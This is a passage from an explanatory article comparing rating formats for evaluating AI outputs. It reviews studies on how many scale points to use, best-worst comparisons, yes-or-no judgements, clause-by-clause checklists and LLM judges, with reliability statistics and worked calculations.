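| 7 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 84 | 69 |
| 8 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 83 | 69 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 82 | 73 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 83 | 76 |
| 11 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 78 | 73 |
| 101 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 71 | 79 |

Retest reliability rose with the number of points up to eight or nine, then fell slightly. The two-point scale was significantly less reliable than the scales with 6 to 10 points, and the three-point scale was significantly less reliable than those with 6 to 11. The four-point and 101-point scales were each significantly less reliable than the eight- and nine-point scales. Of the 55 possible pairs among the eleven scales, only these 15 differed at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about three, so the overall pattern is probably real,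 even if one or two of the individual differences aren't.

But the five-point scale didn't differ significantly from any other scale, including the two-point one. So the retest figures don't clearly settle the choice between yes-or-no and 1-to-5 ratings, which is probably the most common choice in AI evaluation.

Preston and Colman concluded that scales with 2, 3 or 4 points were clearly the least reliable and least valid, and that scales with 7, 9 or 10 points were generally preferable. The evidence on validity is weaker than this suggests. The scales' correlations with the overall rating did not differ significantly from one another. The overall rating was also a 0-to-100 score given by the same person on the same questionnaire, so it may have favoured finer scales.

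On another measure, the two-point scale did significantly worse than all the others. Preston and Colman correlated the ratings of each aspect on each scale with a combined score from all eleven scales. The average correlation was 0.87 for the two-point scale and ranged from 0.90 to 0.97 for the others. However, most of the ratings in the combined score came from scales with five or more points, so a two-point scale would have trouble matching it closely even if people used it perfectly consistently.

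The wording also put the two-point scale at a disadvantage. All the printed scales had "very poor" at one end and "very good" at the other, with only numbers in between. A customer who thought the service was decent could circle a 3 or a 4 on the five-point scale, but on the two-point scale she had to choose between "very poor" and "very good". A question such as "Was the service acceptable?" would have put the boundary in a more useful place. The extreme labels may partly explain why people gave the two-point scale only 18 out of 100 for letting them express their feelings.

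Even so, the two-point scale did better than the simple model predicts. If people's fine-grained ratings correlate at 0.94 from one occasion to the next, splitting them at the median should lower the correlation to about 0.78, but the actual figure was 0.88. People may have remembered which of the two answers they gave. If the retest figures are for totals of the five aspects, adding them up would also have made up for some of the coarseness of the two-point answers.

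In Preston and Colman's study, people scored the two-point scale at 87 for quickness and the five-point scale at 85, and they found the five-point scale slightly easier to use. These ratings give little evidence that yes-or-no questions save much effort. The quickness scores are people's impressions, since the study didn't time anyone.

### Studies that found little difference

Earlier experiments had found that the number of points hardly mattered on scales of up to nine points. According to Preston and Colman's summary, the psychologist A. W. Bendig's studies of 1953 and 1954 found that retest reliability was roughly the same on scales with two, three, five, seven and nine points. Agreement between raters was also roughly the same from three to nine points, and reliability fell at eleven.

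In 1971 Michael Matell and Jacob Jacoby went further and argued that two or three points could be enough. According to Sauro's *Is a Three-Point Scale Good Enough?*, they divided 360 psychology students among eighteen versions of a 60-item questionnaire about values, with 2 to 19 points per item, and gave each student the same version again three weeks later. Reliability and validity differed little between versions.

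This is weak evidence that the number of points doesn't matter, because only 20 students answered each version. With 20 people, a retest correlation of 0.80 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.55 to 0.92. A study this small would usually miss a gap as large as the one between Preston and Colman's two-point and eight-point scales. The questionnaire was also long, and adding up many answers hides how coarse each one is.

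A simulation by Donald Lehmann and James Hulbert, published the following year, qualified the result. According to Sauro, they found two or three points adequate for averages over many people and many questions, but recommended at least five or six for a single question. Even with 30 questions added together, using six or seven points instead of three roughly halved the error. A rater who gives one overall score for helpfulness is answering a single question, so Matell and Jacoby's defence of short scales doesn't apply to that score.

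In a larger and more recent experiment, *Does the number of response options matter?*, Simms, Zelazny and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 1,358 undergraduates to versions of a personality questionnaire with 2 to 11 options, or to a version where they marked a point on a line. Scales with two to five options were less precise. But validity, measured by how the personality scores correlated with other measures, didn't follow the same pattern, so it wasn't clear that the extra precision was useful.

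Most reviewers have nevertheless recommended more than three points, though they agree less on how many to use. *Response options*, a summary of this literature, lists three reviews, which favour five to nine points, five to eight, and seven. Of the 12 studies Sauro looked at, 11 recommended more than three.

### What the simulations assume

*The Effect of Number of Rating Scale Categories* (Cicchetti, Showalter and Tyrer, 1985) reports a simulation of agreement between raters, which seems to be the closest simulation to rating AI outputs. Pairs of simulated raters each scored 200 cases on scales with 2 to 100 points, with 10,000 runs for each set of conditions. Reliability rose steeply from two points to three, kept rising until about seven, and then almost levelled off. For example, when the raters gave identical scores to 60% of the cases, the ICC was 0.54 with seven points and 0.59 with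 100.

However, Cicchetti and colleagues fixed the raters' exact agreement at 30%, 50%, 60% or 70%, and kept it at that level whether the scale had two points or a hundred. Real raters match less often when the scale has more points. In the example with *r* at 0.6, the raters match on 70% of answers when they say yes or no, but on only about 36% when they use a five-point scale.

Holding exact agreement fixed nearly guarantees the result. Suppose that raters match on 60% of cases, use all *k* points equally often, and scatter the remaining 40% of their scores at random over the other combinations. Their expected ICC is then approximately

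1 − 0.4 × k / (k − 1).

This gives 0.20 for two points, 0.53 for seven and 0.60 for a hundred, very close to the simulation. The curve rises for the same reason plain kappa did in the earlier table, and it flattens because there are soon hardly any chance matches left to remove. So the simulation mostly reflects how the statistic corrects for chance. It can't show whether people are more consistent with seven options than with two.

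Cicchetti and colleagues said their conclusion applied only when the categories divide up an underlying continuum and the investigator has no good prior reason to choose a particular number of points.

Other simulations let agreement vary with the number of scale points. Lozano, García-Cueto and Muñiz (2008), in *Effect of the Number of Response Categories on the Reliability and Validity*, simulated samples of 50 to 500 people answering 30 related questions, with two to nine options per question. Reliability and validity improved with more options, but the gains were small beyond seven, and the best range was four to seven. However, these figures are for a 30-question scale, and a single helpfulness rating has no other answers to average out its errors.

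In *Don't Let Your Likert Scales Grow Up To Be Visual Analog Scales*, Sun, Schmidt and Henry (2025) simulated answers to single questions. They gave each simulated person a true score, added an error, and sorted the results into evenly spaced categories, varying the number of categories from 2 to 100. They then checked how well the recorded answers ranked people by their true scores. When the size of the error stayed the same, accuracy improved quickly at first and levelled off somewhere between 5 and 10 options, and adding more options did not reduce it.

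Sun and colleagues then dropped the assumption that people perceive a quality equally well on every scale. Someone who can tell a 3 from a 4 on a five-point scale may be guessing when choosing between 63 and 64 out of 100. When the error in perception grew slowly with the number of options, the best number of options was seven. It fell to five when the error grew faster, and to four when it grew fastest.

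Those optimal numbers depend on growth rates that Sun and colleagues chose, and nobody has measured the rate for people rating AI outputs. People also don't always do worse on long scales. Sun and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Haslbeck and colleagues in which people reported their moods six times a day for two weeks, either on a seven-point scale or by marking a point on a line. The line ratings generally correlated more strongly with measures of mental illness.

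In the hidden-quality model, with *r* at 0.6 and a shared bar, a five-point scale gives a correlation of 0.55 and a yes-or-no question gives 0.41. For yes or no to do as well, raters' typical error would have to be about a third larger when they choose a grade than when they choose yes or no. That could happen if the instructions explained the pass mark carefully but not the difference between a 3 and a 4. It seems less likely if they described all five points equally well.

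### Why opinion surveys are a poor guide to rating outputs

Retest reliability measures how closely a person's ratings match their own earlier ratings. A generous customer who gives every shop a 9 will probably do the same next week, which makes the ratings look more reliable. When several people rate the same chatbot answer, differences in generosity count as disagreement, as do differences in other habits, such as never using the top score. A longer scale leaves more room for these habits, so it could improve retest reliability while doing little for agreement between raters.

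Disagreement over what earns a yes matters less in a retest, because each rater is compared only with her own earlier answers. A customer may have an odd idea of good service, but her yes-or-no answers will be stable if she keeps to it. A panel of equally stable raters can still disagree, because each may have a different standard for a yes.

In Preston and Colman's study, people chose which shop or restaurant to rate, so differences in the scores reflected both the places and the customers. A developer wants to measure differences between outputs and treats differences between raters as noise. Outputs from good models may also differ much less than a random collection of shops does, which would make the ratings less reliable. This loss could be worse on coarse scales, because most of the outputs may end up in a single category.

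Few of the older studies had people judge something other than their own opinions or experiences, and those few don't clearly favour long scales. Percival Symonds argued in 1924 that seven points gave the best agreement between raters, but Bendig later found roughly the same agreement with three points as with nine. Cicchetti and colleagues describe a 1979 study, which two of them had worked on, where psychiatric assessments were as reliable when symptoms were marked present or absent as when they were scored from 0 to 100. Cicchetti and colleagues thought the result was probably peculiar to that sample, but assessing symptoms resembles rating a chatbot's answers more than filling in a customer survey does.

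## What happens when people rate the same model outputs on different scales?

No format is consistently best when people judge the same outputs in different formats. Comparative judgements tend to be more reliable than graded ratings when the outputs are close in quality, as long as raters can still see a difference. Changing the range of a graded scale, for example from 0–5 to 0–100, makes no consistent difference. Most of these experiments had no yes-or-no condition, so they give only indirect evidence of how binary judgements would compare.

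### Four ways to judge the same summaries

Tang, Fabbri and colleagues (2021) report one of the more direct comparisons of rating formats in *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries*. Crowdworkers judged source faithfulness, here meaning whether a summary was factually consistent with its news article. The four models that wrote the summaries are long out of date, but the comparison is still useful.

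The researchers took 100 articles from each of two datasets: CNN/DailyMail, whose summaries typically have three sentences, and XSum, whose summaries have one. Models trained on XSum are known for making factual errors. Each block of work contained five articles with four summaries each, and three workers judged every block. No worker could judge more than two blocks across the whole study, so each rating format had mostly different raters.

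Some workers rated each summary on a five-point scale and others on a ten-point scale. In the best-worst format, workers picked the most and least faithful of an article's four summaries. A fourth format added a three-point rating of how far apart those two were. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for individual summaries. It also gives split-half reliability, the correlation between the four models' scores from one group of judgements and their scores from another.

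| Format | CNN/DailyMail: alpha | CNN/DailyMail: split-half | XSum: alpha | XSum: split-half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-point scale | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.93 |
| Ten-point scale | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Best-worst | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Best-worst plus size of gap | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.93 |

On CNN/DailyMail, agreement among workers was barely above chance with the five-point scale and much higher with best-worst choices. On XSum, the gap nearly disappeared, and the graded scales had slightly higher split-half reliability than plain best-worst choices.

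Split-half reliability is a fairer way than alpha to compare graded scales with best-worst choices, because alpha reflects different kinds of agreement in the two formats. Two people using a graded scale can agree that all the summaries of a difficult article are poor, which raises alpha. People making best-worst choices only compare summaries of the same article, so they can't record that kind of agreement.

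But a correlation across only four models is unreliable. On the five-point scale, the average ratings for CNN/DailyMail were 4.02 for the best model and between 3.86 and 3.89 for the other three. Those three are so close that a little noise could reorder them. On XSum, one model trailed at 2.79 while the others scored between 3.29 and 3.43. Any format that rates the weak model clearly lowest will get a high correlation, even if it orders the other three badly. The five-point and ten-point scales ranked the second and third XSum models in opposite orders.

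Alpha also rose on both datasets when the scale went from five points to ten. The gain was larger than expected from the bell-curve model, since a five-point scale in the earlier example lost only about a twelfth of the correlation between raters. On CNN/DailyMail, many ratings were 4s and 5s, so workers were in effect using a much shorter scale, and extra points could help more than usual. Some of the gain may also come from differences between the workers.

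Exact agreement would have been a misleading way to compare these scales, because people agree more often by chance when they have fewer options. On CNN/DailyMail, workers disagreed about the rating of 88% of summaries on the five-point scale and 96% on the ten-point scale, although alpha was higher on the ten-point scale. They disagreed about only 75% in the best-worst format, but that format has just three outcomes (best, worst or neither), and three people choosing at random would disagree about 84% of summaries.

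Tang and colleagues also checked whether workers agreed with themselves. A week after the original task, 43 workers redid 860 judgements without advance notice. Their ratings on the five-point scale changed by an average of 0.92 points. Random picks from all five points would change by 1.6 on average, and random picks from 3, 4 and 5 by 0.89. If most of the ratings fell in that upper range, the workers were barely more consistent than if they had guessed. The retest covered only the five-point scale, so it can't show whether best-worst choices are more consistent.

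### Why close outputs favour comparison

A lenient rater and a strict one can give the same two summaries very different scores but agree about which is better. Differences in leniency add noise to graded ratings but cancel out in comparisons, because each rater is equally lenient towards both outputs.

Removing differences in leniency between raters improves reliability proportionally more as the outputs become more alike. Suppose that differences between outputs, differences in leniency and leftover error each have a variance of 1. The intraclass correlation (ICC) of a single rating is then 0.33, and removing the leniency term raises it to 0.50, which makes the ratings 1.5 times as reliable. If better models shrink the variance between outputs to 0.25, removing the leniency term raises the ICC from 0.11 to 0.20, which makes the ratings 1.8 times as reliable.

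Tang and colleagues suggest another reason: a worker using a graded scale can give two good summaries a 5 and move on, while a worker who has to name the best one must look for a difference. This helps only if the summaries differ in quality.

Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, found that people agreed less about repetition when they had to rank summaries than when they rated them, but agreed more about coherence. The summaries covered 100 CNN/DailyMail articles, with four model summaries and a reference summary for each. In separate studies, people either rated the five summaries from 1 to 7 or ranked them from best to worst, with no ties allowed. Three people judged every summary. Agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.18 with rankings and 0.27 with ratings for repetition, and 0.43 with rankings and 0.22 with ratings for coherence.

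Most summaries had no repetition and got a 7. Steen and Markert suspect that the rankings were therefore partly arbitrary, and some raters complained that the lack of repetition made the summaries hard to rank.

Comparison worked better for faithfulness, even though most CNN/DailyMail summaries also scored well on that quality. One likely reason is that two mostly faithful summaries can still differ in details that a careful reader will find, while two summaries without repetition are equally free of it. The best-worst format also takes less work, since people only pick two of four summaries instead of ranking all five. A developer who wants to use comparisons can first run a trial that allows ties. If raters call most pairs equal, forcing them to choose will mainly add noise.

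The format had little effect on how the systems ranked, even where it changed alpha a great deal. For repetition, ratings and rankings put all five sources of summaries in the same order. For coherence, the two orders differed only in the placement of the reference summaries and one model, whose scores were too close to separate statistically. Split-half reliability was at least 0.91 in every condition. Each source received 300 judgements, so most of the individual disagreement averaged out. The choice of format matters more when a developer has few ratings or needs to judge a single output.

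### What a comparison costs

Comparison tasks can require few answers but a lot of reading. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, had people judge how positive 3,207 English words and short phrases were. On the rating scale, people scored one term at a time from −4 to 4. In the best-worst task, they saw four terms and picked the most and least positive. Those two picks show how the terms compare in every pair except the middle two, which is five of the six possible pairs. A term's score was the percentage of times it was picked as most positive minus the percentage of times it was picked as least positive.

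The researchers collected about 64,000 responses with each method. They then split each set in half and ranked the terms separately using each half. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.98 for best-worst and 0.95 for ratings. Best-worst reached 0.95 with three responses per term in each half, while the rating scale needed ten.

Three best-worst responses per term is 70% fewer than ten ratings, but each best-worst response involves reading four terms, which makes twelve readings per term instead of ten. Reading a word takes almost no time, so best-worst scaling may still save time on this task. That saving could disappear for chatbot answers that each take two minutes to read.

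The time each format takes depends on whether raters are going to read all the outputs anyway. In the summary experiments, raters in every format saw all the summaries of an article, and when Steen and Markert timed them, ranking took less time overall. For coherence, rankings assessed the systems more accurately for the same working time. For repetition, rankings were less efficient at first but caught up as raters did more of them.

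Kiritchenko and Mohammad's results also fit the idea that comparison helps most when items differ only slightly. The two methods differed most on positive phrases containing a negation, such as "nothing wrong", where split-half reliability was 0.79 for best-worst scaling and 0.17 for ratings. There were only 83 of these phrases, and most are probably mildly positive, so a rater who wavers between 1 and 2 can change their order. When people saw the same term again on the rating scale, minutes to days later, they changed their rating 37% of the time.

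Steen and Markert found that, for a fixed budget, a ranking of systems is more reliable with one judgement on each of many summaries than with several judgements on each of a few. This is cheaper than changing the rating format. They also warn that standard significance tests treat every rating as independent, even though ratings from the same person reflect that person's habits. In their simulations, this assumption produced up to eight times as many false positives as there should have been. Differences between formats call for the same caution, because a few unusual raters can change alpha.

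### When ratings and rankings contradict each other

People can reach different verdicts on the same outputs when the rating format changes. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) collected ratings and rankings of the same model answers from people and from a language model, then converted the ratings into preferences by checking which answer had scored higher. These preferences disagreed with the rankings in about 60% of cases.

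Many of these conflicts involve ties. People ranked the two answers as equal in 30.9% of pairs but gave them equal ratings in 40.8%, so at least 9.9% of pairs were tied only in the ratings. When people rated one answer higher, they also ranked it higher more than half the time.

Even so, a 60% conflict rate is high. If people's ratings were unrelated to their rankings, and neither answer had an advantage, these rates of ties would lead to conflicts in about 67% of pairs, counting a tie in one format and a preference in the other as a conflict.

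Some of these conflicts must arise because people are inconsistent in any format. To know how many come from the change of format, a researcher would need to have people rank some pairs twice and rate some answers twice. Tang and colleagues' retest suggests that reversals within a single format could be common.

But people also seem to judge different things. The written explanations that *Peering Through Preferences* collected indicate that people's preferences shifted with the format. The tenant's question about leaving early shows how this could happen. The short reply about clause 9 answers the question, so it might get a 4 on its own. Next to a longer reply that covers the deposit, its most obvious feature is that it doesn't mention the deposit. Both judgements are reasonable, but the rating is closer to "does this do the job?" and the comparison to "what could be better?". A developer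 should choose between them based on which question she needs to answer, not just on which has the higher alpha.

### Do continuous scales help?

Some researchers have argued for continuous scales, which have no fixed steps, such as a line on which the rater marks a position. *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output* (2019) credits Anja Belz and Eric Kow with showing the advantages of these scales over discrete ones in six experiments published in 2011.

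In 2018, Jekaterina Novikova and colleagues introduced a method called RankME, in which raters see several outputs together and score each one relative to a reference output with a set value. In a version that *Towards Best Experiment Design* tested, the reference was worth 100 and raters could give any score from 0 to 999. An output that seemed twice as good as the reference would get 200.

*Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) used RankME to evaluate 20 systems and a baseline, and reports that RankME makes people's ratings significantly more consistent than other ways of collecting them. Li and colleagues cite Novikova's work as evidence that fine-grained scales lead to more agreement than coarse ones.

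RankME is weak evidence that extra points on a scale improve agreement, because it changes several things at once. It removes the upper limit, gives everyone the same reference point and puts the outputs side by side. The summary experiments found that comparison can improve agreement without a continuous scale, so the extra points may contribute little to the improvement. To isolate their effect, an experiment would have to keep the reference and the side-by-side layout and change only the number of available answers.

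### Twelve people, three ranges

In a January 2026 study, Li and colleagues had twelve graduate students score the same 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100, changing only the range of the scale. The items came equally from six benchmarks, which covered tasks such as judging chatbot answers, summaries and toxic language. The students used the three scales in random order, about a week or more apart, with the items shuffled each time.

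The ICC for the average of all twelve students was 0.957 on the 0–5 scale, 0.941 on 0–10 and 0.953 on 0–100. The implied ICCs for a single rater differ more, at 0.65, 0.57 and 0.63. A developer would need five students on the 0–5 scale, seven on 0–10 and six on 0–100 to get a panel with an ICC of 0.90.

The table shows the single-rater ICCs implied by the panel figures for all the items and for three of the benchmarks.

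| Items | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Chatbot answers (25) | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Truthfulness of answers (25) | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| News summaries (25) | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.68 |

The best range depends on the task. Students agreed most about chatbot answers and truthfulness on the 0–5 scale, but most about summaries on the 0–100 scale. With only 25 items in each group, some of these differences are probably due to chance. On all three scales, the ICCs for chatbot answers and truthfulness are lower than those for the full set, probably in part because the full set mixes very different tasks, so its items vary more.

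The poor overall result for 0–10 may be due more to a few of the students than to the scale. Among the six women, the panel ICC was between 0.92 and 0.93 on all three scales. Among the six men, it was about 0.90 on 0–5 and 0–100 but 0.84 on 0–10. One or two men using the 0–10 scale unusually could account for the lower figure.

The study tested whether people respond differently to different ranges of numbers, not how many options a scale should have. The students could give fractions on every scale. The instructions for chatbot answers allowed one decimal place on the 0–5 scale, which makes 51 possible scores rather than six. A student who wanted to say "a bit better than a 3" could write 3.4 on that scale and 68 on the 0–100 scale. The study therefore can't show whether six whole-number options work better than 101. It also didn't include a yes-or-no question, so it can't show whether graded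 ratings work better than binary ones.

### A pilot that ended in yes or no

Binary judgements have been rare in this field. Steen and Markert counted 95 human evaluations in papers from 2017 to 2019 on new summarization systems. Of these, 43 used graded ratings and only four used binary judgements.

Subasic and colleagues ran pilots comparing a yes-or-no question with other formats for rating the reasonableness of a chatbot's next turn. They chose yes or no for reasonableness and three levels for style. They say people see reasonableness as all or nothing, so other formats would only add noise.

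This evidence is thin because Subasic and colleagues base the choice on what participants found confusing or difficult, not on a measured difference in agreement. People can disagree on questions they find easy, and hard questions can still produce useful answers, as with coherence rankings that have a low alpha but a split-half reliability of 0.98.

The instructions also give some reason to doubt that reasonableness is all or nothing. Raters could answer "no" if the reply was incoherent, rude, far too wordy or added nothing helpful, and one suggested test was whether the user would be "generally happy" with the conversation. Wordiness and happiness both come in degrees, so raters could only agree on a yes or no if they drew the line in similar places.

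In the full study, where five people judged each turn, the reasonableness scores hardly differed between models. Every model scored above 80% of the maximum except the baseline that gave random replies. Subasic and colleagues ended up treating reasonableness as a sanity check and left it out of most of their analysis. The models may have been about equally reasonable, but a yes-or-no question would give the same result if some were barely acceptable and others were excellent, so we can't tell which was true from these ratings.

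A better pilot, still inexpensive, could have thirty raters judge the same 100 replies in both formats, a week apart. The designer could then run the split-half test of model rankings described earlier. She should choose replies of mixed quality, including some borderline ones, because raters can tell a sensible reply from a random one in almost any format.

### AI judges

Researchers can test many more scales on AI judges than on people, and the choice of scale affects the judges' ratings. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models rate the sentiment and toxicity of sentences on four scales, then converted all the scores to a 1-to-7 scale. Changing the scale alone shifted a judge's bias, meaning its average difference from human ratings, by up to 0.93 points for toxicity. Most of this came from a scale running from −3 to 3, perhaps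 because the models treated zero as "neutral" instead of as moderately toxic. Without that scale, the average shift for toxicity was only 0.07 points. Results for yes-or-no judgements are mixed. When Subasic and colleagues had an AI judge compare the content of two replies, its yes-or-no answers correlated with human ratings at 0.40 and its 1-to-5 ratings at 0.26. On conversations from another dataset, the correlations were 0.32 and 0.41. The yes-or-no correlations used a different statistic, so they aren't strictly comparable with the others. None of this settles which scale people should use, because how a model uses numbers comes from its training, and it doesn't get tired or remember last week's ratings as a person might. The people in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study also rated the sentences only from 1 to 7, so the study can't show whether a scale from −3 to 3 would have shifted their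 ratings as well.

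## Does splitting a vague quality into yes-or-no questions help?

Replacing one broad rating with a list of yes-or-no questions usually makes scores more consistent, though much of the gain probably comes from asking more questions. The list may also leave out part of what people mean by the quality. Raters can still disagree about narrow questions, as physicians did in more than a fifth of cases when they judged AI responses against yes-or-no criteria.

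### The case for pass or fail

Many people who build AI products prefer binary judgements. Hamel Husain, an AI engineer, publishes the reasons on his website in an AI Evals FAQ entry, *Why do you recommend binary (pass/fail) evaluations instead of 1-5 ratings* (2025). The entry argues that raters disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4 and often pick a middle score to avoid a hard decision, while a pass-or-fail question forces them to decide and takes less time. Developers who want to track gradual progress can count how many narrower checks pass, such as "4 out of 5 expected facts included", instead of rating factual accuracy from 1 to 5.

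Forcing a rater to choose yes or no helps when somebody has to act on the choice, such as a developer picking out the answers that need fixing. But it hides the rater's uncertainty without removing it.

The AI Evals FAQ also claims that graded scales need larger samples to detect differences, but in the bell-curve model used earlier, they need smaller ones. A yes-or-no question that splits outputs in half keeps about 64% of the information about a small difference between two chatbots, while a five-point scale with equally used points keeps about 89%. A developer would therefore need about 1.4 times as many outputs with the yes-or-no question as with the five-point scale, unless the five-point scale made ratings much noisier.

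The advice to count narrower checks is better, but it gives the developer a graded scale rather than a binary score. Raters answer yes or no to each check, and five checks give six possible totals, from 0 to 5.

### Two changes at once

A checklist changes both how many answers a rater can choose from and how much each question covers. Either change is possible without the other, as in these questions about a summary's faithfulness to its source.

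| | Graded answer | Yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| Whole summary | How faithful is the summary, from 1 to 5? | Is the summary faithful? |
| One clause at a time | How well does the source support this clause, from 1 to 5? | Does the source support this clause? |

Most studies compare a graded rating of the whole text with yes-or-no questions about its parts, so they can't show whether the answer format or the smaller questions caused any improvement in agreement. For example, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of scoring rubrics, cites work by Mallinar and colleagues, who broke graded health rubrics into yes-or-no criteria and significantly improved agreement between raters. They also kept only the criteria most relevant to each health question, which may have helped too.

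In theory, a yes-or-no answer should be less reliable than a rating with more options, but the total over many such answers can still be fairly reliable. Suppose two raters' answers to any one question correlate at only 0.2. By the Spearman-Brown formula, their averages over 25 such questions would correlate at 0.86. This assumes that the questions all measure the same quality and that the errors are independent, which is optimistic, since a rater who misreads one sentence may get several questions wrong.

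### Long summaries, judged clause by clause

Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023), in *LONGEVAL*, compared human ratings of whole texts with human judgements of individual clauses. They used 120 summaries of science-fiction stories and biomedical papers, typically a little over 200 words long. In one method, three annotators rated the faithfulness of each whole summary. In the other, three annotators judged, yes or no, whether the source supported each clause, and the summary's score was the percentage of yeses.

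The table shows how much annotators' scores for the same summary typically differed, as a standard deviation on a 100-point scale. For some of the biomedical summaries, the researchers stopped the models from copying six words in a row from the source paper.

| Summaries | Whole-summary ratings | Clause-by-clause scores |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical papers | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical papers, copying limited | 11.7 | 9.3 |
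| Average | 14.0 | 7.8 |

Both methods ranked the sources of the summaries in the same order, with human writers ahead of two models on the stories and on the biomedical papers with limited copying. This is some evidence that the methods measure the same thing, though two random rankings of three sources would match one time in six.

The methods differed in more than the size of the question, since different people did the whole-summary ratings and the clause judgements. The scales differed too. The whole-summary raters used a 1-to-100 scale for stories, but the instructions for biomedical papers asked for a score from 0 to 5, so each step was worth 20 points out of 100. If two annotators give a 4 and the third gives a 5, the standard deviation is 9 or 12 points, depending on the formula. With 25 clauses, one changed answer moves the score by only 4 points. Part of the drop on biomedical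 papers could therefore come from replacing a coarse scale with a finer one, which is the reverse of the usual argument for binary judgements.

Smaller questions also didn't make up for poor raters. In a trial where annotators looked for planted errors in individual clauses, crowdworkers got 62% right, with a kappa of 0.15, while freelancers with professional writing experience got 90% right, with a kappa of 0.71.

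### Why a smaller spread isn't enough

A smaller spread doesn't necessarily mean more reliable scores. If Krishna and colleagues had divided every whole-summary rating by two, the average spread would have fallen from 14.0 to 7.0 points, below the clause-by-clause figure, but the ratings would have been no more useful for distinguishing faithful summaries from unfaithful ones.

Averaging shrinks the spread too, even when the answers are worthless. Suppose annotators don't read the summaries and say yes to each clause with a probability of 80%. For a summary with 25 clauses, the standard deviation of their scores is

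√(0.8 × 0.2 / 25) = 0.08,

or 8 points out of 100. That is almost the same as the 7.8 points in the experiment, but these scores contain no information about the summaries. Their intraclass correlation (ICC) is zero.

To calculate the ICC, a researcher also needs to know how much the summaries really differ. The spread between annotators doesn't measure this, so the following table uses several assumed values.

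| Method | Spread between annotators | Real spread between summaries | ICC of one annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole summary | 14.0 | 20 | 0.67 |
| Clause by clause | 7.8 | 20 | 0.87 |
| Clause by clause | 7.8 | 11 | 0.67 |
| Clause by clause | 7.8 | 5 | 0.29 |

The clause score is much more reliable than the whole-summary rating if summaries differ as much on both, but it has no advantage if they differ only about half as much on the clause score. This could easily happen. A rater might give a summary 2 out of 5 because one mistake reverses the main finding, but if the other 24 clauses are correct, its clause score is 96%.

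Two other results suggest that the clause scores did contain more information. First, annotators agreed about individual clauses well beyond chance, with a kappa of 0.74 for stories and 0.53 for biomedical papers. Second, Krishna and colleagues correlated people's scores with those of automatic metrics and checked how much the correlations changed when they resampled the annotators. On biomedical papers, the average uncertainty in the correlations was 0.15 with clause scores and 0.35 with whole-summary ratings. Shrinking the scale alone can't explain this improvement, because dividing every score by two wouldn't change a correlation.

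Clause-by-clause judging still had the advantage of collecting many more answers. If errors were independent, averaging three or four people's whole-summary ratings would also cut a 14-point spread to about 7.8. That might not take more time than judging each clause, since annotators without hints in the planted-error trial took a median of 41 seconds per clause, which would be about 17 minutes for 25 clauses.

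The advantage also shrank when annotators judged fewer clauses. With half the clauses, the spread was 30 to 40% larger. With 30% or fewer, the whole-summary ratings had the smaller spread on biomedical papers. This was partly because each annotator got a different random selection of clauses. Judging half the clauses may still be worthwhile when a developer mainly needs to rank summaries, since the ranking stayed close to the one from the full set.

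### Checklists for AI judges

*CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested checklists with 12 LLM judges. People first broke each quality, such as fluency or relevance, into narrower parts and wrote a yes-or-no question for each part. A language model then added questions and filtered out unsuitable ones. A text's score was the share of questions answered yes, so 15 out of 20 gave 0.75.

They compared this with G-Eval, a common method in which an LLM judge gives each quality one graded score. The table shows agreement between the judges on news summaries and on replies in conversations.

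| Judges and texts | G-Eval: alpha | Checklist: alpha | G-Eval: kappa | Checklist: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12, summaries | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| All 12, replies | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Three GPT models, summaries | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Three GPT models, replies | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

The checklist did better in every row, but the size of the gain depends on the statistic. When the GPT models judged replies, alpha rose from almost zero to 0.54, while kappa rose only from 0.50 to 0.54.

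The checklist's alpha and kappa are also identical in every row, as one would expect if Lee and colleagues calculated them from the individual yes-or-no answers. If so, the table compares agreement on individual answers with agreement on overall scores. A developer who wants to rank texts by their checklist scores needs to know how closely the judges agree on those scores.

The checklist scores also generally agreed more closely with human ratings, especially for judges that had done badly with G-Eval. On summaries, GPT-4o's correlation with human ratings rose from 0.32 to 0.50, while Mistral-Large, the best G-Eval judge, improved only from 0.52 to 0.55. Lee and colleagues say the yes-or-no format isn't the only reason for the better agreement, which would mean splitting the quality into smaller questions also helps.

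Their test with people is less encouraging, because it gives no sign that people agree more when they use a checklist. Three people used the checklist to judge the relevance of 100 summaries, and their kappa was 0.53. Lee and colleagues cite a kappa of about 0.7 for the people who originally rated this dataset on a graded scale. The raters were different and the earlier figure isn't specifically about relevance, so the comparison doesn't show that the checklist lowered agreement.

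Checklists don't always help AI judges either. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) tested eight judges with six ways of generating checklists. The judges used a checklist only when their repeated verdicts on the same output were inconsistent. In pairwise comparisons, using checklists this way made a statistically significant difference in 20 of 48 cases. When the judges scored outputs one at a time, it made no significant difference in any case.

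### Physicians and narrow questions

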